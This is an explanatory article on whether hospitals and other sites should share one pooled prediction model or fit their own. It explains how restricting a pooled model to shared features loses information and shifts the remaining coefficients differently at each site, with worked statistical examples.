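# Pooled prediction models across hospitals, banks and other sites: how restricting them to shared features makes them brittle

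## The choice between one model for all sites and a model for each

A prediction model is a rule, fitted to past records, that uses what an organisation knows about a person to estimate what will happen to them. Hospitals use such models to estimate the risk of infection, readmission or death, and lenders to estimate the risk of default. When the records come from several sites, someone must choose between fitting one model to all of them and fitting a separate model to each site's records. This choice also determines what information a model can use, because a single model for all sites can use only what every site records.

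Four American medical centres faced this choice in a project on antibiotics. Doctors treating an infection often have to pick a drug 24 to 72 hours before the laboratory can report which drugs work against it. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the laboratory's findings from the health records of Stanford Health Care, East Carolina University Health, UT Southwestern and Mass General Brigham. The four centres supplied about 7.5 million results, each for one patient's culture and one antibiotic.

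Each of these centres is a site, a source of data with its own population and recording practices. A bank or a US state can also be a site. Features, also called covariates or predictors, are what a site records about a person, such as age or earlier infections. All four centres could supply a patient's earlier antibiotic use, so it is a shared feature. UT Southwestern could not supply vital signs, so they are a local feature of the other three.

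A group of hospitals can get prediction models in three ways. Each hospital can fit a site-specific model to its own records, using every feature it has. The group can fit one pooled model to the combined records, using only the features they share. A pooled model is universal if it is meant for every site, including ones that join later. Or one hospital can build a model that the others use unchanged, which *Prediction across healthcare settings*, a study of admissions from emergency departments, calls a ready-made model.

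### Fitting and scoring a model

Fitting a model means choosing numbers. In the simplest kind, each feature has a coefficient, a weight that sets how far the feature moves the prediction. Suppose a hospital predicts readmission within 30 days like this:

risk = 0.08 + 0.04 × (admissions in the past year) + 0.002 × (age − 60)

A 70-year-old with two earlier admissions gets a prediction of 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.18. The outcome is 1 if she is readmitted and 0 if she isn't, so the prediction is off by 0.82 or 0.18, and the squared error is about 0.67 or 0.03. The fitting procedure chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of these squared errors over all past patients. For a pooled model, the sum includes patients from every site, so one set of coefficients has to serve them all.

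Real models are usually a little more elaborate, but the principle is the same. Logistic regression transforms the weighted sum so that the result stays between 0 and 1, and it uses a slightly different formula to penalise errors. The antibiotic project used ensembles of decision trees, which have no single weight per feature.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model gives a random patient who had the outcome a higher risk than a random patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Halving every predicted risk would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of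 10% have the outcome.

A model can rank people well by risk and still estimate their risks badly. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. On the records of 2 million patients, their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but the Framingham score overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2, and most of that difference is overtreatment.

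It also matters where the test patients come from. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) used trial records of about 20,000 trauma patients to fit a model of death within 28 days, with four real predictors and ten columns of noise. The model built on all the data had an AUROC of 0.815. When they built it on small samples and scored it on the same patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. It was usually too high because the model had overfitted, meaning that its coefficients fitted chance patterns in the sample.

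Testing on fresh patients from the same hospitals, or estimating the optimism by resampling, corrects for this. Neither measures how well the model works at other hospitals. That requires external validation, which tests the model on patients from a site that supplied no training data. A group with several sites can imitate it through leave-one-site-out validation, training on all sites but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating for each site. ISARIC 4C, a British covid-19 model, was validated this way with 74,944 patients in nine regions, and Collins and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.77 across the regions.

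The antibiotic project's pooled model had a median AUROC of 0.765 for urine cultures from inpatients, but all four hospitals in that test had also supplied training data. The model's performance at a fifth hospital could be quite different.

### What each option offers

The statistical argument for pooling is that more patients reduce overfitting. This matters most when the outcome is rare, because a model can learn little from a handful of cases, however many other patients are in the data. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) used 122,251 intensive-care stays from three health systems. Severely low blood sodium appeared after the first day in about 0.2% of them. At that rate, the smallest system, with 22,000 stays, would have about 44 cases to learn from, and the three together about 245. *Generalizability of predictive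 models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) compared local mortality models with models carried over from other hospitals and concluded that hospitals lose performance by developing models alone.

This advantage shrinks as a site accumulates its own records. Burkhart and colleagues found that a model trained at the other two health systems generally beat a local model trained on few patients, and that local models became competitive after roughly 3,000 training examples. Once each system used its full records, pooling added between 0.002 and 0.013 to the average AUROC, depending on the type of model. Access to more data is therefore a strong reason for a small hospital to use a pooled model, but a rather weak one for a large hospital.

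Separate models for each site also take more work to maintain. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues released 23 pooled models, one for each combination of antibiotic, culture type and care setting they covered. Separate sets for the four hospitals would have meant 92 models to calibrate, monitor and refit. The models need refitting because patients and medical practice change. When the team trained on earlier records and tested on later ones, the AUROC dropped by about 0.04.

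Separate models can also be more convenient, though. The hospital network in *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) chose to train a model for each hospital. Its hospitals differed in size, services and patients, and the team introduced the models one hospital at a time to earn the leadership's trust. Each hospital also had its own software for converting raw entries into features and filling in missing values, so one model could not simply run everywhere.

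The main advantage of a site-specific model is that it can use local features. In the emergency-department study, earlier admissions, age and triage score predicted admission at every site, but some useful features were specific to one hospital, such as particular staff members, zip codes and laboratory tests. Models trained on a site's own data reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.94, while models trained at one other site and used unchanged reached 0.62 to 0.85. The drop was smaller when a model moved from one children's hospital to another.

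A hospital might still want a ready-made model, because it can start using one without any training data or statisticians of its own. But nobody knows in advance how well the model will work there. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* tested three such models at 47 other children's hospitals. One was adequately calibrated at 3 of the 47, and the other two at 9 each. One compromise is for a central team to develop the model and each hospital to calibrate it on its own data, as in *A scalable approach for developing clinical risk prediction applications in different hospitals* (2021).

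Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues (2026) compared single-site and pooled models by simulation in *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data*. They created five sites of 1,500 patients each, made the true coefficients differ between sites by a set amount, and treated the fifth site as the target. When the coefficients differed moderately, a model fitted only to the target's own patients had an error of 0.028 with 25 patients and 0.008 with 150. The pooled model's error reached 0.082 in the worst case, and adding target patients to its training data did not help, since even 150 were few compared with the 6,000 from the other four sites.

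### How sites differ

Whether pooling helps depends on how the sites differ. In covariate shift, the distribution of the features, P(X), differs between sites, but the probability of the outcome given those features, P(Y | X), is the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) mentions a city hospital that takes over rural primary care practices. Its patients may now be older on average, but if the change is only covariate shift, a 75-year-old with a given set of symptoms has the same risk as before.

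Concept shift is a difference in P(Y | X), the relationship between the features and the outcome, between sites or over time. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) uses the example of food stamps. US states have different eligibility rules, so a household with a given income and number of children may qualify in one state but not in another. The relationship can also change at a single site. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alert after covid-19 altered the link between fever and bacterial sepsis.

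Covariate shift is fairly harmless to a pooled model, provided the model has the right form, because the extra variety only adds information. Under concept shift, no single set of coefficients can be right in both states. In the food-stamp example, though, adding a feature for whether the household's income is under its own state's limit removes much of the concept shift, because that feature means the same thing everywhere. So whether a difference between sites counts as concept shift depends partly on which features the model has. Reddy and colleagues make the general point that missing features disrupt relationships that would otherwise hold across sites.

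In real data the two kinds are hard to tell apart. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, researchers fitted the same logistic regression at four sites. Longer stays were associated with fewer readmissions at one site and more at two others. This may well be concept shift, but coefficients can also disagree when the true relationship is a curve shared by all sites and each site fits a straight line to a different stretch of it (Behrens, Nolde and colleagues, 2026, *Distinguishing case-mix from context heterogeneity in prognostic regression model synthesis settings*). In that case the remedy is a model that can fit the curve, and splitting the data by site would lose precision with no benefit.

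Transportability is how well a model keeps its performance at a site that did not supply its training data. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) report in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which Homer Warner built in 1961, failed on data from elsewhere. They think modellers should expect this of every probabilistic clinical model, even a carefully trained one, because sites differ in what staff choose to measure, when and how. The loss of performance varies. When Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested their Stanford-only models for inpatient urine cultures at the other three hospitals, the largest drop they displayed was for vancomycin at East Carolina, from an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.738.

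The kind of shift also determines how much a new site can learn about a model's performance before using it. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) shows how to estimate that performance from the new population's features and outcomes from only the old population. The method requires certain conditions, chiefly that there is no concept shift. If there is, the new site needs its own outcomes to estimate performance.

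### The claim to test

The case against universal models has four steps. As more sites join, the set of shared features shrinks. Once a feature is dropped, the coefficients of the remaining ones start to differ from site to site, even where they would have been the same with the full set. A single fitted model averages these coefficients. That average is then wrong by different amounts at different sites, and sometimes in different directions.

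Each step could hold in one setting and fail in another. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) demonstrates the second step with a model of employment that was trained in West Virginia without education as a feature. The model performed worse when applied in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Omitting education was enough to produce the concept shift between the two states.

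However, a dropped feature may carry little information, or the differences between sites may be small compared with the noise that pooling removes. The antibiotic project kept 610 of its 677 candidate columns. Adding each patient's hospital as an input, so that the pooled model could treat the hospitals differently, changed the median AUROC by less than 0.001. This is some evidence that these four hospitals can share one model of the features they have in common, but it doesn't show how much better the three hospitals with vital signs could have done by using them.

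## How the set of usable features shrinks as sites are added

The antibiotic project lost 67 of its 677 candidate columns before it had a pooled model. This kind of loss is covariate-set shrinkage. In *Transfer Learning with Heterogeneous Feature Spaces in Linear Regression*, Zheng, Huang and Zhao (2026) write Θₖ for the set of features that site k records, so the features shared by K sites are the intersection Θ₁ ∩ Θ₂ ∩ … ∩ Θ_K. Adding a site can shrink this intersection or leave it unchanged, but can't enlarge it.

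### From each site's records to one list

A team first lists the variables that each site holds and then maps them to common names. *Prediction across healthcare settings* reports that this mapping was time-consuming even with three hospitals. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (Burger, Sergeev and colleagues, 2024) mapped nine databases from intensive care and emergency departments to 141 variables. Norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, appeared under 64 separate entries, 41 of them in eICU, a database of about 200 American hospitals. Antibiotics took up 1,173 entries, which the paper merged into one indicator of whether a patient received any. Merging drugs into groups increases the overlap between databases, because hospitals that use different antibiotics still share the broader feature, but it removes the information about which antibiotic each patient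 received.

Some variables can't be mapped because OMOP, a standard layout for research databases, has no matching concept for them. *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026), on translating records from another clinical format into OMOP, reports that such gaps are frequent. A standard software package for building models on OMOP data excludes every unmapped variable and, by default, any that appears less than 0.1% of the time, according to *Developing a Machine Learning Model for Predicting 30-Day Major Adverse Cardiac*, a study of surgical patients.

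It's hard to say how much information is lost in mapping itself. *Development and validation of a prognostic model predicting symptomatic hemorrhagic transformation*, a study of stroke patients across a network of databases, describes the loss as "minimal" and says problems are more likely at sites that never recorded the strongest predictors. But whether a variable counts as available at a site can depend on how thoroughly researchers searched for it. Azam and Singh (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, treated six medication variables as unavailable in eICU, including vasopressors (drugs like norepinephrine) and diuretics. Burger and colleagues had found those 41 norepinephrine entries in the same database, and 62 for one class of diuretic.

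The number of usable features also depends on the availability rule. The strictest rule keeps a feature only if every site has it. A looser rule might require three sites out of four and leave the cells blank at the fourth, which requires a model that tolerates blanks. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues used both rules. They considered a block of related columns if at least three hospitals could supply it, then cut the pooled antibiotic models down to the columns that all four shared. They kept the three-hospital rule for a second set of models, which predict resistance in a known organism. The 677 candidates leave out any block that only one or two hospitals had, so the share of features lost from the hospitals' full records must be larger than 67 in 677 suggests.

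A raw count of columns can also overstate the shrinkage, because teams drop some columns for other reasons. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) starts with 65 columns for 206 hospitals and ends with 29 predictors of how long patients stay in intensive care. Some of the excluded columns were identifiers or facts known only after discharge, which no model should use. Others were potentially informative, such as variables with more than 25% of their values missing and a diagnosis field with over 500 categories.

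### How fast the list shrinks

If each site records each of 200 variables with probability 0.9, independently across sites and variables, one site has about 180 of them. The expected number that all K sites record is 200 × 0.9^K, which is about 118 for five sites and 24 for twenty. With four sites, requiring that at least three record a variable, instead of all four, raises the expected number from about 131 to about 190.

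In practice, some variables are much more common than others. Nearly every hospital records age and sex, but few record a research questionnaire. Suppose instead that every site records the same 150 variables and has a 0.6 probability of recording each of the other 50. One site still records 180 on average, but the list of shared variables now shrinks quickly at first and then levels off at 150. The numbers in both columns below are invented for illustration.

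| Number of sites | Shared features, all 200 recorded with probability 0.9 | Shared features, 150 always recorded and 50 with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 |
| 5 | 118 | 154 |
| 20 | 24 | 150 |

For a given average recording rate, more features remain shared if some are recorded more often than others than if all are recorded equally often, as long as the sites are independent. Sites usually aren't independent, because gaps follow countries, software and types of patient. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) combines four intensive-care databases. Only the two American ones include patients' race, and the Swiss one lacks the type of intensive care unit. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, point out that one Boston hospital changed its recording software in 2008,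 so its older and newer records come from different systems.

The choice of which sites to pool partly determines which features remain usable, and one unusual site can remove more of them than several ordinary ones. Of Londschien and colleagues' nine databases, a Chinese children's hospital and a Chinese database of patients with suspected infections had only very sparse measurements of mean arterial pressure, which doctors need to diagnose circulatory failure. A strict availability rule could remove blood pressure from a model of circulatory failure because of these two databases. The team excluded both from training in most experiments, along with a third dissimilar database, reasoning that someone building a model for ordinary adult units would do the same.

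In Burger and colleagues' table of drugs, fluids and blood products across nine databases, at least 12 of the 28 treatment groups are missing from one or more databases, so a model restricted to shared features would lose them. Levosimendan, a heart drug, appears in only three. The groups are fairly broad, so a list of individual drugs would presumably overlap less.

A variable that every site records can still be missing for most patients or time points. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) uses five intensive-care databases with the same 94 variables, divided into hourly cells. Even in the densest database, four of every five target cells are empty. Park, Sung and colleagues (2021), in *Weight-Based Framework for Predictive Modeling of Multiple Databases With Noniterative Communication*, wanted all 27 variables of a standard severity score for each patient in eICU. Only 6,269 of 200,859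 stays, about 3%, had all of them and a recorded outcome. Requiring every feature may therefore exclude many patients.

### What tends to drop out

Vital signs were the most conspicuous loss in the antibiotic project. UT Southwestern lacked them, so none of the 23 released models uses temperature or blood pressure. The other excluded columns were laboratory, comorbidity and timing variables that not every hospital had. The project also left out the number and length of earlier hospital stays, because the harmonised data didn't include them for all four hospitals.

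Pooled models also commonly lose scores that only some hospitals calculate. The Children's Hospital Early Warning Score, for example, is used only at some paediatric hospitals, so a pooled model can't include it, even though staff at those hospitals have already condensed a child's condition into a number.

Pooling also limits timing data to the precision of the site with the coarsest records. Mass General Brigham had exact timestamps, but whole-day dates elsewhere couldn't show whether an antibiotic given on the day of a culture came before or after the culture was ordered. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues therefore discarded same-day events at all four hospitals. This was sensible, because with those events included, 53.8% of Stanford's orders seemed to follow an antibiotic given that day, and many of those drugs were presumably treatment for the infection being tested. Removing them raised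 the median time since the last antibiotic from 0 to 70 days. However, Mass General Brigham lost some genuine same-day history that it could have used on its own.

Workflow variables, such as which staff member saw the patient, rarely have equivalents elsewhere. Detailed codes tend to lose their detail, as with the antibiotics that Burger and colleagues merged, but they can keep it when sites share a coding system. In the antibiotic project, 506 of the 625 columns in the final inventory are indicators for individual medical conditions. (The inventory is larger than 610 because it combines columns from all specimen types and care settings.) Dozens of rare diagnoses may matter less than one blood pressure reading, so the share of columns that survives is a poor measure of how much information is kept.

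### One name, several measurements

A feature that passes the availability rule may still mean different things at different sites. The antibiotic project included the Area Deprivation Index, a ranking of how disadvantaged a patient's neighbourhood is. Three hospitals supplied a national percentile, and Mass General Brigham supplied an average over the zip code. The feature was among the ten most influential in 15 of the 23 models. The outcome data also differed between sites. Laboratories had measured most of the results directly, but the project used rules to infer the rest from other results, and the inferred share ranged from 7.1% at East Carolina to 21.4% at Stanford.

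Burger and colleagues avoided some of these mistakes. They didn't combine troponin T and troponin I, two blood markers of heart damage that a careless mapping could merge. They also left out a table of prescriptions from one database, because a prescription doesn't show that the patient received the drug. Such care is harder in a large common format. In the openEHR translation, 35 of the 87 OMOP columns in use draw on more than one source field.

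Even the same measurement can mean different things at different sites because staff take it for different reasons. In the emergency-department study, a calcium test strongly predicted admission at one hospital, where it was part of a routine set of tests for sicker patients. At another, a height measurement predicted admission because staff measured height almost only in patients who needed chemotherapy or had severe eating disorders. A rule that selects features by availability alone would keep both variables.

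Harmonisation can also favour one site's scale. Burkhart and colleagues sorted each laboratory value from their three health systems into ten bins. They took the bin limits and a vocabulary of 1,344 events from the Boston training data and applied both unchanged to the other two systems. A value in the lowest tenth in Boston may be ordinary in Chicago, and an event absent from the Boston training data has no entry of its own in the vocabulary.

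### What a dropped feature costs

Let Y be the outcome, X the shared features and Z a feature that the pool drops. The best possible prediction, judged by squared error, is the average outcome among people with the same features. That is E[Y | X, Z] for a model that has Z and E[Y | X] for one that doesn't. In each case the remaining error is the variance of the outcome around that average. The law of total variance splits the variance among people with the same X into two parts:

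Var(Y | X) = E[Var(Y | X, Z) | X] + Var(E[Y | X, Z] | X)

The first part remains even for a model that knows Z. The second is the spread in true risk among people who look identical to the pooled model. Its average over the whole population is the price of dropping Z:

increase in the best achievable squared error = E[Var(E[Y | X, Z] | X)]

A variance is never negative, so dropping a feature can never improve the best achievable model.

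The readmission formula from the previous section gives a 70-year-old a risk of 0.10 with no admissions in the past year and 0.18 with two. Suppose half of all 70-year-olds are in each group and the formula is exactly right. A model that uses only age predicts 0.14 for all of them, which is 0.04 away from each person's true risk and adds 0.04² = 0.0016 to the mean squared error. Even with both features, that error is about 0.119 because readmission is partly chance, so the increase is little more than 1%. But patients with risks of 10% and 18% now get the same prediction. This can matter a great deal to a hospital that offers extra care above a 15% threshold, because the patients at 18% no longer qualify.

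Dropping Z does not increase prediction error when Z adds nothing to X. If laboratory results already provide most of the predictive information in a patient's blood pressure, dropping blood pressure increases the error only slightly. The increase can also differ between sites, because both the spread of Z and its effect on the outcome can differ.

### When a shorter list predicts better

The formula compares perfect models, but the coefficients of a real model are estimated from limited data. In ordinary linear regression, this adds roughly σ²p/n to the expected squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise, p the number of coefficients and n the number of patients. Dropping q features therefore lowers the expected squared error by about σ²q/n and raises it by E[Var(E[Y | X, Z] | X)]. With few patients, the decrease can be larger than the increase.

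In the readmission example, the count of earlier admissions is worth keeping once there are about 75 patients. If it took 67 columns to carry the same information, they would be worth keeping only above about 5,000 patients. Judging by its split, the antibiotic project had roughly 84,000 training results for ceftriaxone in inpatient urine, but only about 5,000 for the same drug in inpatient respiratory samples. The information value here is invented and ensembles of trees don't follow the regression formula exactly, but on these figures, losing 67 columns could hurt the urine model and make little difference to the respiratory one.

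A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the outcome per feature. The ten hospitals studied by Park and colleagues had 525 deaths between them, or about 52 each, which by that rule supports only five features at a typical hospital. Even after the team cut the 27 variables to 11, most of the hospitals had too few deaths, while the combined data had enough for all 27. Pooling reduces the number of available features but increases the number that the data can support, and for small hospitals the second effect may well matter more.

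The two effects don't have to apply to every feature equally. Zheng and colleagues show that when a method fills in missing covariates, the error in each coefficient can shrink in line with that feature's effective sample size, which is larger when more sites record it. Keeping only the features that every site records is cruder, because it drops a feature missing from one site out of twenty just as it drops one missing from nineteen.

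### What the antibiotic project tested

Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tried adding the hospital as an input, which changed the median AUROC by less than 0.001. They also tried GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which gives extra weight in training to the sites where the model does worst. At Mass General Brigham, GroupDRO's median AUROC was 0.711, against 0.720 for ordinary pooling. The team released the models without a hospital input, along with an optional adjustment for the local rate of resistance. The models' median AUROC across hospitals ranged from 0.691 at Stanford to 0.715 at East Carolina.

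The hospital input had a negligible effect, but this doesn't show that the features work the same way everywhere, because the other inputs may already identify the hospital. The median patient's deprivation score was 3 at Stanford and 80 at East Carolina, so a tree that splits on deprivation separates most of the two hospitals' patients. The team acknowledges that influential features may be proxies for the site.

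The gain from pooling is also uncertain. At Mass General Brigham, the team scored the Stanford-only models on the hospital's full cohort, with a median of 18,869 cultures per model, and the pooled models on a test subset with a median of 3,729. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects differences in patients as well as the effect of pooling. The team also chose between pooled versions by their average AUROC at that hospital, which slightly inflates the chosen version's score there.

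None of this measures how dropping the columns affects the models' performance. The methods section says the consequences of losing vital signs will be discussed, but the discussion section doesn't cover them and the extended data contain no test of them. A simple test would be to fit the same models at the three hospitals that have vital signs, with and without them, and compare the scores on the same patients. One complication is that the vital signs could include readings from later on the day of the culture, which a doctor choosing a drug wouldn't have yet. The public version of the tool uses a shorter set of features for this reason.

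### Measured costs

Other studies suggest that the loss in predictive performance from dropping features varies from almost none to noticeable. *Admission laboratory parameters for early risk stratification after aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage*, a 2026 study of patients with a type of brain bleed, compares models with and without whole groups of features. For deaths in hospital, adding laboratory and imaging data to the clinical features raised the AUROC by only 0.006 from 0.821 (confidence interval for the gain: −0.029 to 0.042). There were only 107 deaths, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Laboratory data did help to predict patients' neurological outcomes, so how much performance a hospital loses without the same features could depend on what it is predicting.

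*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) estimates how much workflow information helps prediction. In eICU, models that also used observation patterns (what staff measured and when) had a log loss about 0.004 lower than models without them. Log loss is an error measure that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The interval was 0.003 to 0.005, so the benefit seems real but small. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed some of the observations.

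Azam and Singh come closest to measuring the effect of shrinking the feature set. They predicted blood pressure from the records of one Boston hospital, first with 22 features and then with the 16 that were also available in eICU. For systolic pressure, R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains, fell from 0.248 to 0.214, and the typical error rose from 14.84 to 15.27 mmHg. The loss is visible but small, and some of it may come from a difference in patients, because the team trained the 16-feature model only on the 6,010 patients with complete data and the 22-feature model on 7,167.

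The test on eICU does not settle whether the shorter feature list transfers better to new sites, because the results conflict. The 16-feature model had a lower typical error than the model with the longer list (17.32 mmHg against 18.69) but a worse R² (−0.115 against −0.024). A negative R² means that a model does worse than predicting the average for everyone. On the same patients, a lower squared error always means a higher R², so either the two models were tested on different patients or one of the figures is wrong.

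## Why dropping a feature makes the others behave differently at each site

The loss in the previous section arises within a single site, where a model with fewer features has less information. Dropping a feature also changes the coefficients of the remaining features, and the size of the change can differ between sites even when the dropped feature affects the outcome in the same way everywhere.

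Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, want to predict each inpatient's blood sugar tomorrow. One useful feature is blood sugar today, X. Another is today's dose of corticosteroids, Z, which are anti-inflammatory drugs that raise blood sugar. Hospital C keeps its drug doses on paper, so a pooled model has to do without Z. The numbers are illustrative. X and Z are in standard units, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 at every hospital, and the true relationship is the same at all three:

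Y = Xβ + Zγ + error, where β = 1 and γ = 1

If two patients get the same steroid dose and one has blood sugar a unit higher today, that patient's blood sugar will be a unit higher tomorrow, on average.

### The coefficient on the remaining feature

Write Σ_XX,k for the covariance matrix of the shared features at site k, and Σ_XZ,k for the covariances between the shared features and the dropped ones. With one feature of each kind, as here, both are single numbers. The error is uncorrelated with X and Z. Given plenty of data, a linear regression of Y on X alone at site k has the coefficient

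θ_k = (Σ_XX,k)⁻¹ Σ_XY,k

The true relationship determines the covariance of X and Y on the right:

Σ_XY,k = Cov_k(X, Xβ + Zγ + error)

Σ_XY,k = Σ_XX,k β + Σ_XZ,k γ + 0

Putting this into the first line gives

θ_k = β + (Σ_XX,k)⁻¹ Σ_XZ,k γ

β and γ are the same at every site, so only (Σ_XX,k)⁻¹ Σ_XZ,k can vary. This is the coefficient from a regression of Z on X at site k, and it measures how much the steroid dose tends to differ between patients whose blood sugar differs by one unit. Econometricians call the whole second term omitted-variable bias, and the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes it as the product of two coefficients, one for Z on X and one for Y on Z. The term is a bias if the goal is to estimate β, but θ_k is still the best coefficient available for predicting Y at site k without Z.

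Since all the variances are 1, the coefficient of Z on X is just their correlation, and θ_k = 1 + correlation.

| Hospital | Correlation of X and Z | Coefficient on X alone | Extra squared error from losing Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| C | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

The correlations differ because the hospitals use steroids differently. At A, most patients on steroids are on long courses, so the drug has already raised today's reading. When blood sugar is high, doctors at B reduce the dose slightly and doctors at C reduce it much more. A patient at C whose blood sugar is one unit above average tends to get a dose 0.8 units below average, so tomorrow's reading tends to be only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 units above average.

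The last column is the error added by dropping Z, γ² × (1 − correlation²) from the previous section, and it doesn't track how much the coefficient changes. B loses the most information, but its coefficient changes the least. C loses the least, because a doctor there could largely guess the dose from the blood sugar, but its coefficient falls from 1 to 0.2. A team that judges features by how much accuracy they add at one site could easily discard one that matters a great deal when the model is used at another.

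Dropping a feature can even change a coefficient's sign. If γ were 1.5, the coefficient at C would be 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and high blood sugar today would predict slightly low blood sugar tomorrow. In the psychiatric readmission study, the coefficient for length of stay changed sign between sites, possibly because of an effect of this kind.

### Sites can differ without different doctors

In the steroid example, the coefficients diverge because doctors behave differently, but they can also diverge when doctors behave the same way. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang, 2026) analyses a hidden factor that influences both the features and the outcome. The factor's influence is the same at every site, and only its distribution differs. The resulting formula is like the one above, and the hidden factor's spread determines the size of the second term.

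Suppose X is the hidden factor plus independent noise with variance 1, and β = γ = 1. If the hidden factor also has variance 1, the coefficient on X is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. At a site with more varied patients, where the hidden factor has variance 4, the coefficient is 1 + 4/5 = 1.8. X predicts the hidden factor better there because noise makes up a smaller share of X's variance.

Nor does the result depend on linear regression. For any model, the best prediction from X alone is

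E_k[Y | X] = Xβ + E_k[Z | X] γ

and the average of Z among patients with the same X can differ between sites in any way at all. It can be a curve at one site and a straight line at another. It can also be higher everywhere at one site. If a hospital gave all its patients one unit more of the steroid, their blood sugar tomorrow would be one unit higher than the same reading predicts elsewhere, with the same slope. An ensemble of trees that estimates E_k[Y | X] perfectly at hospital A will be wrong at C for the same reason as a regression.

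### When the coefficients stay the same

The effect is small if γ is small, and it disappears if γ = 0, meaning that Z adds nothing to the prediction once X is known. With γ = 0.1, the coefficients at the three hospitals would be 1.06, 0.98 and 0.92, and few teams could tell them apart with limited data.

The difference between sites also vanishes if Z has the same relation to X at every site. If the correlation were 0.6 at all three hospitals, the coefficient would be 1.6 at all three. It would still be a biased estimate of β, but it would be correct for prediction everywhere. If the average dose at a given blood sugar were also the same, the intercepts would match and the hospitals could share a single model, though they would still lose the information in Z.

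When a pool drops several features, their combined contribution determines how the shared features' coefficients shift at each site. The effects of two dropped features could in principle cancel out, but this is unlikely. A shared feature keeps the same coefficient at every site if its relation to the dropped features, after adjusting for the other shared features, is the same everywhere. This holds even when the other shared features' coefficients differ between sites.

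A site often cannot check whether its case is harmless. Zheng and colleagues point out that a site can't estimate the covariances between X and Z if it never recorded Z. In the example, A and B can compare their correlations of 0.6 and −0.2, but nobody knows the correlation for C, the hospital whose paper records led the group to drop Z. Assuming that C resembles the other two would take for granted what the group needs to check.

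### Logistic models add a second effect

Hospitals and lenders often predict yes-or-no events, and logistic regression is a common choice for this. Dropping a feature that is unrelated to the others pulls the remaining coefficients in a logistic regression toward zero, although it would not change them in a linear regression.

*Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) illustrates this with a randomly assigned treatment that multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by 10. A second variable, spread evenly between −10 and 10, also affects the outcome but is unrelated to who gets the treatment. Among patients with a value of −3, the risk is 4.7% without treatment and 33.2% with it. Among those with a value of 2, the risks are 88.1% and 98.7%. The odds ratio is 10 in both groups. But if the groups are the same size, combining them gives average risks of 46.4% and 66.0%,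 and an odds ratio of about 2.2. Over the variable's full range, the odds ratio is about 1.6.

The logistic curve flattens near 0 and 1, so a treatment changes the probability little for patients who are almost certain to have the outcome or almost certain not to. Averaging over such patients dilutes the treatment's apparent effect. A larger trial wouldn't remove this dilution, because it isn't caused by chance.

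There is a handy approximation for the size of the shrinkage:

coefficient without Z ≈ coefficient with Z ÷ √(1 + 0.346 v)

Here v is the variance of the omitted term Zγ among people with the same X. *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2015) credits the formula to Zeger and colleagues and applies it to patients in different medical centres, where the omitted term is each centre's own effect on the outcome. The constant 0.346 is the square of 16√3/(15π). The formula multiplies the coefficient by 0.86 when v = 1 and by 0.65 when v = 4.

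The approximation works best when the omitted term is roughly normal. In the randomised example, where the second variable is evenly spread and has a very large effect, the formula would give an odds ratio of 1.9, but the true figure is 1.6. The formula also overstates the shrinkage for rare outcomes. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) discusses an older approximation by Gail and colleagues, in which the proportional shrinkage for a small treatment effect is v × p(1 − p), where p is the baseline risk. When v is small, a coefficient would shrink by a proportion of about 0.25v at a baseline risk of 50%, but only about 0.05v at a risk of 5%. Many of the events that hospitals most want to predict are rare, so hospitals may see little of this effect.

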